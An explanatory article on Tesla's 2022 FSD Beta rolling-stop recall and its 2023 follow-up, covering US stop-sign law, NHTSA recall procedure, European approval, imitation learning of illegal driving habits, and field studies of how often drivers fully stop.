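# Learned imitation of bad human driving habits and Tesla's 2022 rolling-stop recall

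## Stop-sign law, driver-assistance software and vehicle recalls

Some carmakers now train their driving software on recordings of human driving, so the software can unintentionally learn common driving habits, including illegal ones. A familiar example is the rolling stop, in which a driver passes a stop sign slowly without fully stopping.

Two episodes at Tesla, the American electric-car maker, are central to the subject, and people often confuse them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, documented the first in *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022). Tesla was recalling 53,822 cars because their software could let them roll through an all-way stop, an intersection where every approach has a stop sign. Tesla had designed that function deliberately, and customers switched it on in a settings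 menu. Software learned the bad habit only in the second episode, in 2023, when Tesla trained a neural network on human driving and had to train it specially to make full stops.

### What a stop sign requires

Traffic law in the United States is mostly state law. In California, *Vehicle Code section 22450* says that a driver who comes to a stop sign at an intersection "shall stop at a limit line, if marked, otherwise before entering the crosswalk". The limit line is the painted line across the lane. Where the road has neither a line nor a crosswalk, the driver must stop at the entrance to the intersecting roadway. A driver who stops with the front of the car already in the crosswalk has therefore broken the rule. The section makes no exception for an empty intersection or a clear view.

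New York State Senate's *§ 146. Stop* defines a required stop as "complete cessation from movement". The California DMV asks for a "full stop" in its *California Driver's Handbook*. Under either wording, slowing to two miles an hour is not a stop. At a yield sign, according to the handbook, a driver need only slow down and be ready to stop for others. A driver who looks around carefully and then rolls through a stop sign is in effect treating it as a yield sign.

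Under the handbook's procedure for all-way stops, everyone stops first, and then whoever arrived first goes first. If two cars arrive together, the driver on the left gives way to the one on the right. The California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 21800* contains the same rule for ties, which covers all-way stops but not intersections with stop signs on only some approaches. Pedestrians have priority throughout. Drivers need to see who stopped and when, and a car that never quite stops makes that harder to tell. Drivers must follow the same procedure at any junction where the traffic lights have failed.

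Americans often call the rolling stop a "California stop". Fox Business' *Tesla recalling 54,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles that may run stop signs* describes it as common but largely illegal, "even in its namesake state".

### Who is driving when the software steers

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes a scale of driving automation with six levels. At Level 0 the car offers at most warnings and momentary interventions such as emergency braking, and at Level 5 it drives itself on every road. At Level 2 the software controls both speed and steering continuously, but NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes the driver as "fully responsible". SAE (2022) states in a chart for the public that you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". The driver must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. Level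 3 is the first level at which the system handles all aspects of driving, though the human must be available to take over on request.

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) is a Level 2 system in customers' cars. Tesla called it FSD Beta at the time of the 2022 recall and later FSD (Supervised). In Europe it is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, the name used in *Q&A* (2026), a briefing from the road-safety group European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). Tesla's robotaxis, however, run as automated driving systems, the category that starts at Level 3.

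California's stop-sign rule applies to "the driver of any vehicle", and at Level 2 the driver is the human. If the software rolls past a stop sign, the person in the driver's seat has committed the traffic violation, because that person was responsible for noticing that the car was not going to stop and for braking. The manufacturer has separate duties under a different body of law, and the driver's responsibility does not remove them.

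### How a US recall works

In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum performance for things like brakes and air bags. No authority approves a car model before it goes on sale, but NHTSA checks compliance afterwards. Tesla itself certified the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a conventional steering wheel or pedals, and put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the process and data behind the certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

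A manufacturer must recall vehicles that breach a federal safety standard. It must also recall vehicles with a safety-related defect, even if no standard covers the part or technology. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for car owners, defines such a defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk to safety and may exist across a group of vehicles of the same design. The definition covers steering components that break suddenly but not ordinary wear to brake pads.

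NHTSA (2016) issued an enforcement bulletin on how this applies to software, as guidance without the force of law. The agency counts software as vehicle equipment, and its definition of software includes data as well as code. That definition seems broad enough to cover a neural network, whose behaviour depends much more on numbers set by training than on instructions written by a person.

NHTSA normally looks for a significant number of failures in ordinary use, where "significant" means little more than "not trivial". But if it already knows the engineering cause of a hazard in software, it doesn't need any failures. It must still show that the risk is unreasonable, which means forecasting future crashes, injuries and deaths. If the hazard is serious enough, even a very small expected number is enough. NHTSA takes that standard from a 1977 appeals court decision about General Motors carburettors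 that could cause engine fires. The court reasoned that the law was meant to prevent serious injuries before they occur.

This matters for rolling stops because most of them end without harm. NHTSA's 2021 *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires manufacturers named by the agency to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. The crash must have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user being struck. A car could roll through an empty intersection every day without appearing in the crash data. If NHTSA could act only after crashes, it would have no basis for acting on this behavior.

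A manufacturer would probably have little success arguing that the supervising driver should have caught the error. In the 2016 bulletin, the agency warned that a semi-autonomous system may itself pose an unreasonable risk if its design does not account for reasonably foreseeable driver inattention.

Most recalls start with the manufacturer, which finds a problem through its own tests or data and must then report it. Others follow an investigation. NHTSA screens complaints from the public and can investigate without a minimum number of them. Anyone may also petition it to look into a suspected defect. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers a recent petition about Tesla's robotaxis, which included three links to video footage. The agency opened a file on the petition in October 2026, with no crashes on record. Opening the file commits it only to deciding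 whether to grant the petition.

When investigators and an internal panel both conclude that a recall is warranted, NHTSA sends the manufacturer a letter requesting one. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency can order a recall. The manufacturer can then contest the order in a federal district court, where the agency carries the burden of proof. In a recall, the manufacturer must write to the registered owners and remedy the defect free of charge.

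A recall can be carried out through a software update that the manufacturer sends over the air, without a trip to the dealer. Tesla and NHTSA disagreed for a time about whether such an update requires a recall notice. In 2021 Tesla updated Autopilot, its more basic driver-assistance package, to better identify parked emergency vehicles, but did not file a notice. The Los Angeles Times reported that NHTSA asked why (*U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices*, 2021). In its letter, NHTSA (2021) took the position that a manufacturer must file a recall notice with any update that mitigates a defect of this kind. The notice puts the defect on the public record, which an update alone would not do.

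The rolling-stop recall came three months later, and Tesla remedied it with an update that disabled the function. Fixing recalled cars through updates is now routine. When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a Tesla recall over a delayed rearview camera image, Tesla had already released the update but had not yet mailed the letters to owners.

### Approval before use in Europe

Unlike in the United States, a vehicle or driving system in Europe needs type approval, a certificate from a national authority that has examined it, before anyone may use it on the road. The Dutch authority, RDW, tested FSD (Supervised) on its own track and on public roads for more than a year and a half before approving it for use in the Netherlands. RDW says the car is not self-driving and the driver remains responsible, which matches the American description of the driver's role.

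RDW warns that European and American Teslas run different software versions, whose functions are not comparable one to one. A driving habit seen in an American Tesla is therefore weak evidence of how a Dutch one drives, and vice versa.

For the approval to cover the whole EU, RDW has to apply to the European Commission, and a majority in a committee of member states has to vote in favour. Meanwhile, countries can approve the system themselves, as Finland did in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026). In early December, ETSC thought the committee might vote on the 15th. A few days later, Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026) reported that France would vote in favour.

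Type approval lets a regulator refuse a rolling-stop function before any customer has it, but the rest of the system is also delayed for a long time. In the United States, a manufacturer can release the same function before a regulator has reviewed it. Testing in advance may still miss a habit that appears only at some intersections, because examiners can object only to behaviour they see.

### Written rules and learned habits

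One way a car can acquire a human driving habit is for engineers to program it in, as Tesla did with the rolling-stop function it recalled in 2022. For example, if a carmaker wants its car to treat quiet intersections as many drivers do, an engineer can add an instruction to continue without stopping when the intersection is clear and the car is moving slowly enough. A colleague can read that instruction and object to it, and an update can remove it.

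The other way is for the software to learn the habit from examples, which is called imitation learning. Engineers collect demonstrations, which are recordings of human driving that pair the car's camera footage with the driver's steering and pedal use. They use these to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the network's output in each recorded scene comes close to what the human did. Nobody has to write an instruction about stop signs. The network will tend to halt at them if the drivers in the recordings did, but if those drivers mostly rolled through at walking pace, rolling through counts as correct during training.

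Engineers want safe, lawful driving, but that is hard to score automatically. They have plenty of data on human driving, and a computer can easily score how closely a network matches it, so they use human driving as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they want. It is a good proxy over most of a journey, since people generally stay in their lane and avoid hitting things. It can be a bad proxy at a stop sign on an empty road, where drivers may roll through without stopping, and a network that imitates them more closely will commit the same offence more reliably.

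A bystander could not tell whether a rolling stop was programmed or learned. NHTSA would not need to know, because under the case law in its 2016 bulletin a defect finding can be based on how the vehicles perform, without an engineering explanation. The difference would probably matter more for evidence. When an engineer has written the function, the cause is in the program, and the agency need not wait for failures. Even the manufacturer may struggle to identify what in the network produces a learned habit, so the case would rely on a record of what the cars did.

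An update can switch off a written function without changing the rest of the software. Engineers usually can't switch off a learned habit this way, because the numbers in the network that produce it also help the car steer and brake everywhere else. To remove the habit, they have to change what the network learns from or add a separate check that overrides the network at stop signs.

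## The rolling-stop function and its recall in 2022

A manufacturer that recalls a vehicle must describe the defect, its cause and the remedy in a report to NHTSA. Tesla's four-page *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) explains in some detail how the rolling-stop function worked.

### The seven conditions

A car running FSD Beta would roll through an intersection only if all of these conditions held:

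1. The function was on in the FSD Beta profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. The software detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
6. Visibility was sufficient as the car approached.
7. Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

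If all seven conditions held, the car went through at 0.1 to 5.6 mph; otherwise, it came to a complete stop. The upper limit is 2.5 metres per second, a round number that an engineer probably picked.

The conditions limited the function to intersections where a rolling stop should do the least harm. The car had to make a full stop where only the side road had stop signs, since traffic on the main road doesn't stop there. It also had to make a full stop if any of the roads had a speed limit of 35 mph.

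Tesla does not define "sufficient" visibility or a "relevant" car in the filing. The fourth condition covers only moving cars, so read literally, a car already waiting at another arm of the intersection would not have prevented a roll, even though that car had the right to go first. Tesla may have handled waiting cars elsewhere in the software, but the filing contains nothing about them.

Most of the conditions also depend on the software perceiving the scene correctly. Stumpf (2022), in *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*, pointed out that the car had to identify the all-way stop, the speed limits, and any people and vehicles nearby. If it missed a cyclist, the fifth condition would appear to hold, and the car would skip the full stop when a stop was most useful. The driver would have had little notice. Tesla answered "None" in the form's field for any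 warning that can occur.

Tesla estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. This is expected for a design decision, because every copy of the software contained the function, even in cars whose owners never switched it on.

### When the function arrived and how it was withdrawn

Tesla dates the function to 20 October 2020, when it sent firmware release 2020.40.4.10 over the air to a small group of early-access customers. The next events in its chronology, almost fifteen months later, are meetings with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function and its operating limits. Tesla decided on a recall on 20 January and filed the report on 27 January.

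Tesla described the decision as voluntary in its filing and wrote in a customer notice, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, that it had "proactively issued" the recall. NHTSA had not ordered a recall, but according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, attention to the function on social media had prompted the agency to raise questions with Tesla. Tesla made the decision ten days after the first meeting.

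The remedy was release 2021.44.30.15, which Tesla planned to start sending out in early February. According to the release notes, reproduced in *FSD Beta 10.10* on the enthusiasts' site Not Tesla App, Tesla disabled rolling stops in every profile. Tesla also committed to keeping the function out of later releases. In *Update Vehicle Firmware To Remove Rolling Stop Functionality From Full Self-Driving (Beta)* (2022), Tesla told technicians in the United States and Canada to check the version number on the touchscreen of cars that reached a workshop and update them if necessary. Tesla planned to mail letters to owners on 28 March, well after most cars should have had the update.

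Several accounts date the function to October 2021, a year too late. Stumpf gives this date while citing the filing itself, and two Democratic senators, Richard Blumenthal and Ed Markey, give it in a letter to Tesla that the U.S. Senate (2022) published. The mistake is understandable because Tesla released FSD Beta 10.3 in October 2021, which added the menu of driving profiles. Tesla North's *Tesla 2021.36.5.2 Software Update* (2021) carried the release notes on 23 October, and Not Tesla App's *FSD v10.3 Release Notes* contains the same text. The notes describe profiles "that allow drivers to control behaviors like rolling stops". Most people would have first heard of rolling stops through this menu, and press reports before the recall, such as one in the Deccan Herald, treated the feature as new in that version. When the filing became public, Insurance Journal gave the release date as "Oct.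 20" without a year, which a reader in February 2022 would naturally take to mean the previous October.

However, the notes describe new control over a behaviour that may already have existed. The firmware number in the filing also begins with 2020, and Tesla's bulletin for technicians lists the same release as the first one affected. Tesla therefore introduced the function in October 2020 and added the menu in October 2021.

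The filing does not explain how the function was switched on during its first year. The first of the seven conditions refers to profile settings, which Tesla added only in October 2021. Before then, the cars may have rolled through stops by default, or there may have been an earlier setting. Insurance Journal reported that the number of US cars with FSD Beta grew from a few thousand at the end of September 2021 to nearly 60,000 in January 2022, so most of the recalled cars received the function at about the same time as the profiles or later.

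### Whether Tesla programmed the behaviour

Under the heading for the cause of the defect, Tesla wrote that the function "is designed to allow" the car to go through an intersection without a complete stop. It did not mention neural networks, training data or its customers' driving. The omission proves little by itself, because the form has no question about how the manufacturer developed its software. But Tesla described a deliberate function, and a company that had found its software copying a bad habit from drivers would have had to mention that under this heading.

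Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicly agreed with that description. The Next Web reported that an account that promotes Tesla had written on Twitter that the slow roll was "by design! not a mistake" and was meant to maximise comfort. Musk's reply began with "Indeed".

Tesla's description of its software at the time suggests the same. Ashok Elluswamy, Andrej Karpathy and Musk presented the system in August 2021, ten months after the function's release, at an event recorded in *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021). The system had two main parts. Neural networks turned the camera images into a three-dimensional map of lanes, signs, vehicles and other objects. A separate program, the planner, used the map to decide how the car should move.

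Elluswamy explained the planner in a talk that pharath transcribed in *Tesla AI day 2021*. The planner first searched thousands of possible manoeuvres, used the physics of moving vehicles to predict how each would turn out, and selected one based on safety, comfort and how easily it would get the car to its next turn. A second stage then smoothed the selected path by reducing penalties that engineers had chosen, including those for closeness to obstacles, travel time and discomfort. The seven conditions in the filing would fit into such a planner as a written rule.

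In the questions afterwards, Musk said a car could become much safer than a human "with control and planning primarily in C++", an ordinary programming language, and neural networks handling perception. Karpathy, who led the vision team, said Tesla eventually wanted to train the whole system as one but was getting there incrementally. Greenspun (2023) quotes a consistent account from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which says Tesla's engineers spent years writing and updating hundreds of thousands of lines of C++ by hand to apply rules such as stopping at a red light. A planner that learned from human driving came later.

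In the same talk, however, Elluswamy said that Tesla was working on networks to guide the planner's search, and that these could draw on occasions when drivers had taken over from the software. *Tesla autopilot planning* (chshih2, 2023), a set of technical notes, lists "how close to expert" among the measures for judging paths in the 2021 design. By October 2022 Tesla was scoring possible paths partly with a network trained on driver interventions, according to tweets collected in CleanTechnica's *Similarities Between Tesla FSD And Cruise, Argo AI, & Waymo*. That was eight months after Tesla removed the rolling-stop function, but it suggests that data from human driving was entering the planner around this time.

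There is strong evidence that the decision to skip the stop was programmed. Tesla described the behaviour as designed, customers could switch it on and off, it had numerical thresholds, and Tesla removed it by disabling it. It is harder to rule out that a learned component affected the details, such as how smoothly the car slowed before rolling. Learned networks certainly supplied the planner with its information about the intersection.

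Tesla's engineers may still have been copying human drivers on purpose. The Next Web presented the function as mimicking reckless human driving. That may fairly describe what the cars did, and perhaps what Tesla wanted, but it isn't evidence that a neural network learned the habit from examples.

Senators Blumenthal and Markey asked Tesla when it first considered rolling stops, why, what alternatives it looked at and who gave final approval. Tesla's reply of 4 March 2022, as Insurance Journal (2022) reported it, defended its driver-assistance systems in general terms, arguing that they help customers "to drive safer than the average driver in the U.S." but need the driver's constant attention. The senators had also asked whether any Tesla feature broke traffic law or let drivers direct the car to break it. In a follow-up letter on the U.S. Senate website, they complained that Tesla had failed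 to answer.

### Musk's defence and NHTSA's position

Musk denied there was a safety issue, saying the car "simply slowed to ~2 mph" and continued if the view was clear and there were no cars or pedestrians. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries, warranty claims or field reports related to the function.

In its recall notice, NHTSA described the consequences in a single sentence, saying that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. It responded to the argument that Tesla had meant the cars to behave this way by saying that the law covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe". In an email quoted in Fierce Electronics' *Tesla's rolling stop leads to 53k vehicle recall*, the agency added that it would act immediately if information showed that a safety risk may exist.

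NHTSA seems clearly right that a feature can be a defect even if the manufacturer intended it. Otherwise, a manufacturer could protect any dangerous feature from a recall by showing that it had built the feature on purpose. Tesla cited no breach of a federal safety standard in its filing, so the recall was based on the general duty to remedy unreasonable risks. NHTSA never had to prove that this risk was unreasonable, because Tesla agreed to the recall first.

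Tesla's own documents are also hard to reconcile with Musk's denial. In the filing, Tesla concedes that entering an all-way stop without a complete stop "may increase the risk of collision". In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, it says it has decided that a defect related to motor vehicle safety exists. This is partly standard wording that the recall process requires, so it shouldn't be read as a confession, but Tesla had still formally acknowledged a risk that Musk dismissed.

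The absence of known crashes is limited evidence that the function was safe. Even if all 53,822 cars had the function for 90 days and each rolled through one stop sign a day, they would have made about 4.8 million rolling stops. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, seeing no crashes in that many attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about one crash in every 1.6 million. Judging whether that rate is high would require the crash rate for full stops at the same quiet intersections, which Tesla's filing does not give. The calculation also assumes that Tesla would have heard about every crash, including minor ones.

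Musk's figure of 2 mph is well under half the 5.6 mph maximum in the filing. Both figures could be accurate if cars usually slowed to about 2 mph. A rough calculation shows that the difference matters quite a lot to the argument.

### A worked example

The numbers below are assumptions for illustration and do not come from Tesla or NHTSA. The road is dry and level. The software takes 0.5 seconds to react to a new hazard, after which the car brakes at 5 m/s², which is firm but short of an emergency stop. The car must travel 12 metres from the line to clear the intersection, and it accelerates at 2 m/s².

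A car moving at speed *v* travels *v* × 0.5 metres before the brakes act and another *v*²/(2 × 5) metres while braking. At 2.5 m/s, the limit in the filing, the total is about 1.9 metres (1.25 + 0.63). The crossing time *t* comes from the equation 12 = *vt* + ½ × 2 × *t*². It is about 3.5 seconds from rest and 2.4 seconds from a 2.5 m/s roll.

To estimate the time available for looking, suppose also that a hedge or a parked van blocks the view until the car is 5 metres from the line. The car is then moving at 2.5 m/s and slows evenly to whatever speed it has at the line.

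| Speed at the line | Distance needed to stop | Time over the last 5 m | Time to cross 12 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full stop) | 0 m | 4.0 s, plus any wait | 3.5 s |
| 2 mph (0.9 m/s) | 0.5 m | 2.9 s | 3.0 s |
| 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) | 1.9 m | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

Some of this favours Musk. A car that can stop within 1.9 metres is reasonably under control. It also spends about a second less in the intersection than a car starting from rest, so another vehicle has less time to hit it. If a driver on the crossing road goes through the stop sign at 30 mph, that vehicle covers about 33 metres while the rolling car crosses and about 46 metres while the car starting from rest does. Either car crosses safely if the other vehicle is more than 46 metres away at the start, but the rolling car has a larger margin.

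A rolling stop leaves less time to look before entering the intersection. At 5.6 mph, the car has 2 seconds between first seeing the whole intersection and entering it, while a car that stops has 4 seconds even if it sets off again immediately. In 2 seconds, a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.8 metres, which is enough to step out from behind a parked van. A car making a full stop would have that person in view before it set off, but the rolling car might have to react after crossing the line. Cameras can watch every direction at once, so software probably needs less time than a person does, but extra time still gives it more chances to correct a missed detection.

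The human supervisor does worse than the software. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to realise that the car isn't stopping and hit the brake, the car travels about 4.4 metres before it stops if it was rolling at 5.6 mph, and about 1.4 metres if it was rolling at 2 mph. At 5.6 mph, a driver who begins to react as the car reaches the line will therefore stop in the crosswalk or beyond it.

Musk's argument is fairly persuasive for a car moving at 2 mph if its software has detected everything around it. It is much less persuasive at the speed Tesla permitted, or when the software has missed someone. In those cases NHTSA is right that rolling through a stop can increase the risk, though the agency published no estimate of how often they would occur. The arithmetic also leaves out any confusion over whose turn it is.

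### The recall of February 2023

On 25 January 2023, a year after the first recall disabled the rolling-stop function, NHTSA told Tesla that it had concerns about FSD Beta in four road situations and asked for another recall. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) covers all 362,758 cars that had FSD Beta or were due to get it, nearly seven times as many as the first recall covered.

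NHTSA's acknowledgement, *Full Self-Driving Software May Cause Crash* (2023), lists four problems. The software might enter an intersection with a stop sign "without coming to a complete stop", drive straight on from a turn-only lane, or enter an intersection on a steady yellow light without due caution. The fourth problem concerned speed limits, including a setting that let drivers exceed them.

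Tesla described the stop-sign problem differently from NHTSA. Its filing refers to "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position" at certain stop signs, particularly when no other road users are around. This wording implies that the car did stop, but that someone might think the stop was too short. If NHTSA's description is right, the car sometimes never came to a complete stop, which in many states is a traffic offence, while a brief complete stop is lawful.

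*Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023) reported that NHTSA found the problems during tests for a wider investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. The agency concluded that the software created an unreasonable risk "based on insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws". This goes further than the 2022 notice, which did not mention traffic law.

Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but decided on 7 February to issue the recall "out of an abundance of caution". It reported 18 warranty claims that might be related to the four situations, but no known injuries or deaths. The earliest claim dates from May 2019, well before the rolling-stop function existed. Tesla did not break the claims down by situation, so the number about stop signs is unknown.

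The second filing also gives much less detail about the cause. Tesla explained the cause in 2022 with a full list of conditions, but in 2023 it entered "NR", for "not reported". The cause may have been a written threshold that treated a very low speed as a stop, or a planner that gave too much weight to keeping moving. A third, speculative possibility is that the network trained on driver interventions could have learned to score long stops badly, if impatient drivers often pressed the accelerator when the car lingered at an empty intersection. Without a reported cause, the 2023 recall can't be counted as either a second programmed rolling stop or an early learned one. It came before Tesla put its fully learned driver into customers' cars.

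Tesla was also vague about the remedy, promising an update that would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers", whereas a year earlier it had promised to disable a function. NHTSA replied that Tesla's report did not describe the programme for remedying the defect, and required an amended report. Musk said it was "anachronistic and just flat wrong" to call an over-the-air update a recall. Raj Rajkumar, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that the problems were not straightforward to fix, and that Tesla would have fixed them long before if it could have.

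## How people drive at stop signs and near speed limits

Tesla's engineers programmed rolling stops, a habit most American drivers already had. In most of the counts below, fewer than half the drivers at a stop sign stopped completely. The share depends heavily on how the observer defines a stop and how busy the intersection is.

### Counts of full and rolling stops

For *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, Feest recorded how drivers behaved at three stop signs in Berkeley, California, watching from a parked car in early 1967. Feest used the police definition of a full stop, which required the wheels to stop turning, even if only for a moment. A car made a rolling stop if it passed at 2 to 10 mph and a "half stop" at 10 to 20 mph. Of 391 drivers who met no cross traffic, 14% stopped fully, 62% rolled, 21% made a half stop and 4% did not slow down at all.

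Later researchers put recording equipment in drivers' own cars. *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (Barnwal, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed 32 drivers in the Omaha, Nebraska, area for four weeks, and reviewers classified 3,004 video clips. *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults* (Basulto-Elias, Hallmark and colleagues, 2023) used similar equipment in the same city and analysed 2,596 approaches to stop signs. Neither group is typical of American drivers, because 18 of the 32 in the first study had type 1 diabetes and the 68 in the second were aged 65 to 90. NBC Connecticut's news report *Reckless on our Roads* used a simpler method but filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections.

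| Study | What counted as a full stop | Full | Rolling | No stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feest | Wheels at rest, however briefly | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| Barnwal and colleagues | At rest for at least 2 seconds | 38% | 50% | 12% |
| Basulto-Elias and colleagues | Speed of about zero near the line | 37% | 63% | 0.5% |
| NBC Connecticut | Not defined | 24% | 71% | 5.5% |

The first row covers 241 of the Berkeley cars, including those that met cross traffic, and counts half stops as rolling. The last column is the least comparable across studies because Barnwal and colleagues counted a "no stop" when drivers kept their original speed, while Basulto-Elias and colleagues counted one when the car passed the line at more than 5 mph. Almost all the older drivers who failed to stop therefore passed the line at a speed that Tesla's recalled function, which had a 5.6 mph limit, would also have allowed.

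Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations* gives a lower rate, with 44.5% of vehicles failing to stop properly. Bicycle Colorado's partner deploys enforcement cameras, and the organisers chose places where residents had raised safety concerns, according to the study. Both facts suggest the rate should be high, so the difference probably comes from a looser definition of a proper stop or from busier roads.

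Whether drivers stop fully depends far more on cross traffic than on the city or the decade. In Berkeley, 78% of drivers stopped fully when they met cross traffic and 15% when they did not. Barnwal and colleagues found full stops in 85% of clips where a crossing vehicle affected the driver, against 20% where there was none. Basulto-Elias and colleagues estimated full-stop rates of 85–90% with crossing vehicles and 10–15% without. An overall figure such as 38% therefore depends mostly on how much cross traffic the drivers met.

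Nearly all the intersections in the study of older drivers had stop signs only on the side road. There is less evidence on all-way stops, the only kind at which Tesla's function operated. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a roundup on an Arizona cycling-law site, cites a 1997 count at all-way stops in Gwinnett County, Georgia, in which 7.4% of drivers stopped completely, 59.3% rolled, 22.2% only slowed down, and 11.1% ignored the sign. All four percentages are multiples of 1/27, so the count may have covered as few as 27 cars. There is better evidence that other traffic affects drivers at all-way stops too. InTrans' *Evaluating driver behavior at rural stop-controlled intersections* (2022) reports that, among 276 drivers at 46 rural all-way stops, drivers were 7.6 times more likely to make a full or rolling stop when there was a driver on another approach.

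People also pick up the habit from each other. Researchers in New Zealand found that drivers were significantly less likely to stop if the car in front had not, while a car that did stop made no difference, according to Scoop's *Research shows drivers mimic bad stop sign behavior*. In Massey University's *Stop sign behaviour causes concern*, the researcher Andrew Gilbey predicts that compliance will fall over time as a result. In line with that prediction, *Stop Sign Compliance* reports that full stops at four residential junctions fell from about 37% to 1% over 17 years. These junctions were unusual, however, because the authorities had put up the signs to slow traffic, and drivers tend to ignore signs they consider unnecessary.

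### Tesla's figure of 0.5%

Tesla's own figure is far lower than most of these. During a demonstration drive in August 2023, Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*). Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk first said barely 5%, and his companion corrected him. Isaacson's biography of Musk also discusses people creeping at stop signs, but Teslarati's article on it, *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach*, gives no percentage.

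Tesla's 0.5% is very unlikely to be a share of all approaches to stop signs. In the clips that Barnwal and colleagues collected, full stops by drivers affected by a crossing vehicle made up 23% of all approaches. Those stops alone are dozens of times Tesla's figure. Tesla must have left out most stops for cross traffic, used a much stricter definition of a full stop, or measured something else.

Tesla's 0.5% figure may count drivers instead of stops. Notebookcheck describes it as the share of drivers who come to a complete zero "at all stop signs". Suppose a driver stops fully 38% of the time, independently at each sign. The chance of five full stops in a row is 0.38⁵, or about 0.8%, and the chance of six is about 0.3%. On this reading, Tesla's figure is compatible with the roadside counts. Real drivers are more consistent from one sign to the next than this calculation assumes, so the share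 would take a longer run of signs to fall to 0.5%.

The share of full stops also depends on what speed counts as stopped. One traffic-engineering worksheet has a category called "practically stopped" for speeds of 0 to 3 mph, because a roadside observer can't easily tell such a car from a stationary one. A car's own sensors can, so many apparent full stops would count as rolling stops in Tesla's data. If Tesla also required the car to stop before the limit line, as California law does, the share would fall further. But a strict threshold alone can't explain a share as low as 0.5%, because drivers who wait for a crossing car usually stop completely.

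The sampling rate, or how often the equipment records speed, can also cause real stops to be missed. Both Omaha studies recorded data once a second. If a driver brakes at 2 m/s² to a momentary standstill and immediately pulls away at the same rate, the nearest reading could fall half a second before or after the standstill, when the car is moving at 1 m/s (2.2 mph). A program that counted only readings of zero as stops would miss this one. Counting any reading below 3 mph would catch it but would also include many slow rolls. Barnwal and colleagues had people review video and required two seconds at rest, which avoids the problem but excludes brief but legal stops.

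If Tesla recorded speed 36 times a second, the frame rate Musk gave for the car's cameras, the lowest reading in the same example would be within 0.03 m/s of zero. Tesla should then have found more full stops than the Omaha equipment could, so the sampling rate probably doesn't explain the low figure. The 0.5% is most likely a share of drivers, or a share of stops at empty intersections under a very strict definition, so it is poor evidence that people stop at only one sign in 200.

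### Driving above the speed limit

Speeding is also common, but its frequency is harder to give as one number because a driver can exceed the limit by 1 mph or by 30. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared recordings of traffic with formal versions of traffic rules and found that people frequently broke the speed limit. In a 2018 paper quoted in *Stop Sign Compliance*, 99.97% of drivers surveyed admitted to some illegal behaviour on the road. The survey covered speeding among other offences, so the share who admitted to speeding may be lower, and the figure does not show how often they did it.

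These figures, like those for stop signs, depend on what counts as a violation. Bicycle Colorado counted any speed above the posted limit. The figures it quotes from Maryland and Washington, D.C. count only vehicles more than 10 mph over the limit, and with automated cameras the number of these fell by 62% in Maryland and 82% in Washington. On a Boulder highway with a 50 mph limit, cameras installed in July 2025 reduced the number of people speeding by 80%. Bicycle Colorado is campaigning for such cameras and may have picked the most favourable examples. Still, drops this large suggest that most of these drivers had been choosing to speed and could easily comply when they expected a penalty.

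In the rural research that InTrans describes, drivers travelling at least 5 mph over the limit before an intersection were 2.1 times more likely not to stop at the stop sign. A carmaker that trains a driving system on recordings of such drivers would get examples of both speeding and failing to stop.

### Whether rolling stops cause crashes

Retting, Weinstein and Solomon (2004) reported in *Analysis of motor-vehicle crashes at stop signs in four U.S. cities* that police recorded nearly 700,000 crashes at stop signs a year, about a third of them with injuries. They found that stop-sign violations accounted for about 70% of the crashes in the police reports they studied from 1996 to 2000. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that about two-thirds of crashes at stop signs involved drivers who said they had stopped first.

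Both findings can be true if a "violation" includes stopping and then failing to give way. In that case, the most common danger is pulling out in front of someone, which a driver can do after a legal stop. The institute found that drivers who failed to stop were involved in a relatively small share of crashes, but those crashes caused more serious injuries. It excluded four-way stops, so its results may not apply to the intersections Tesla's cars rolled through.

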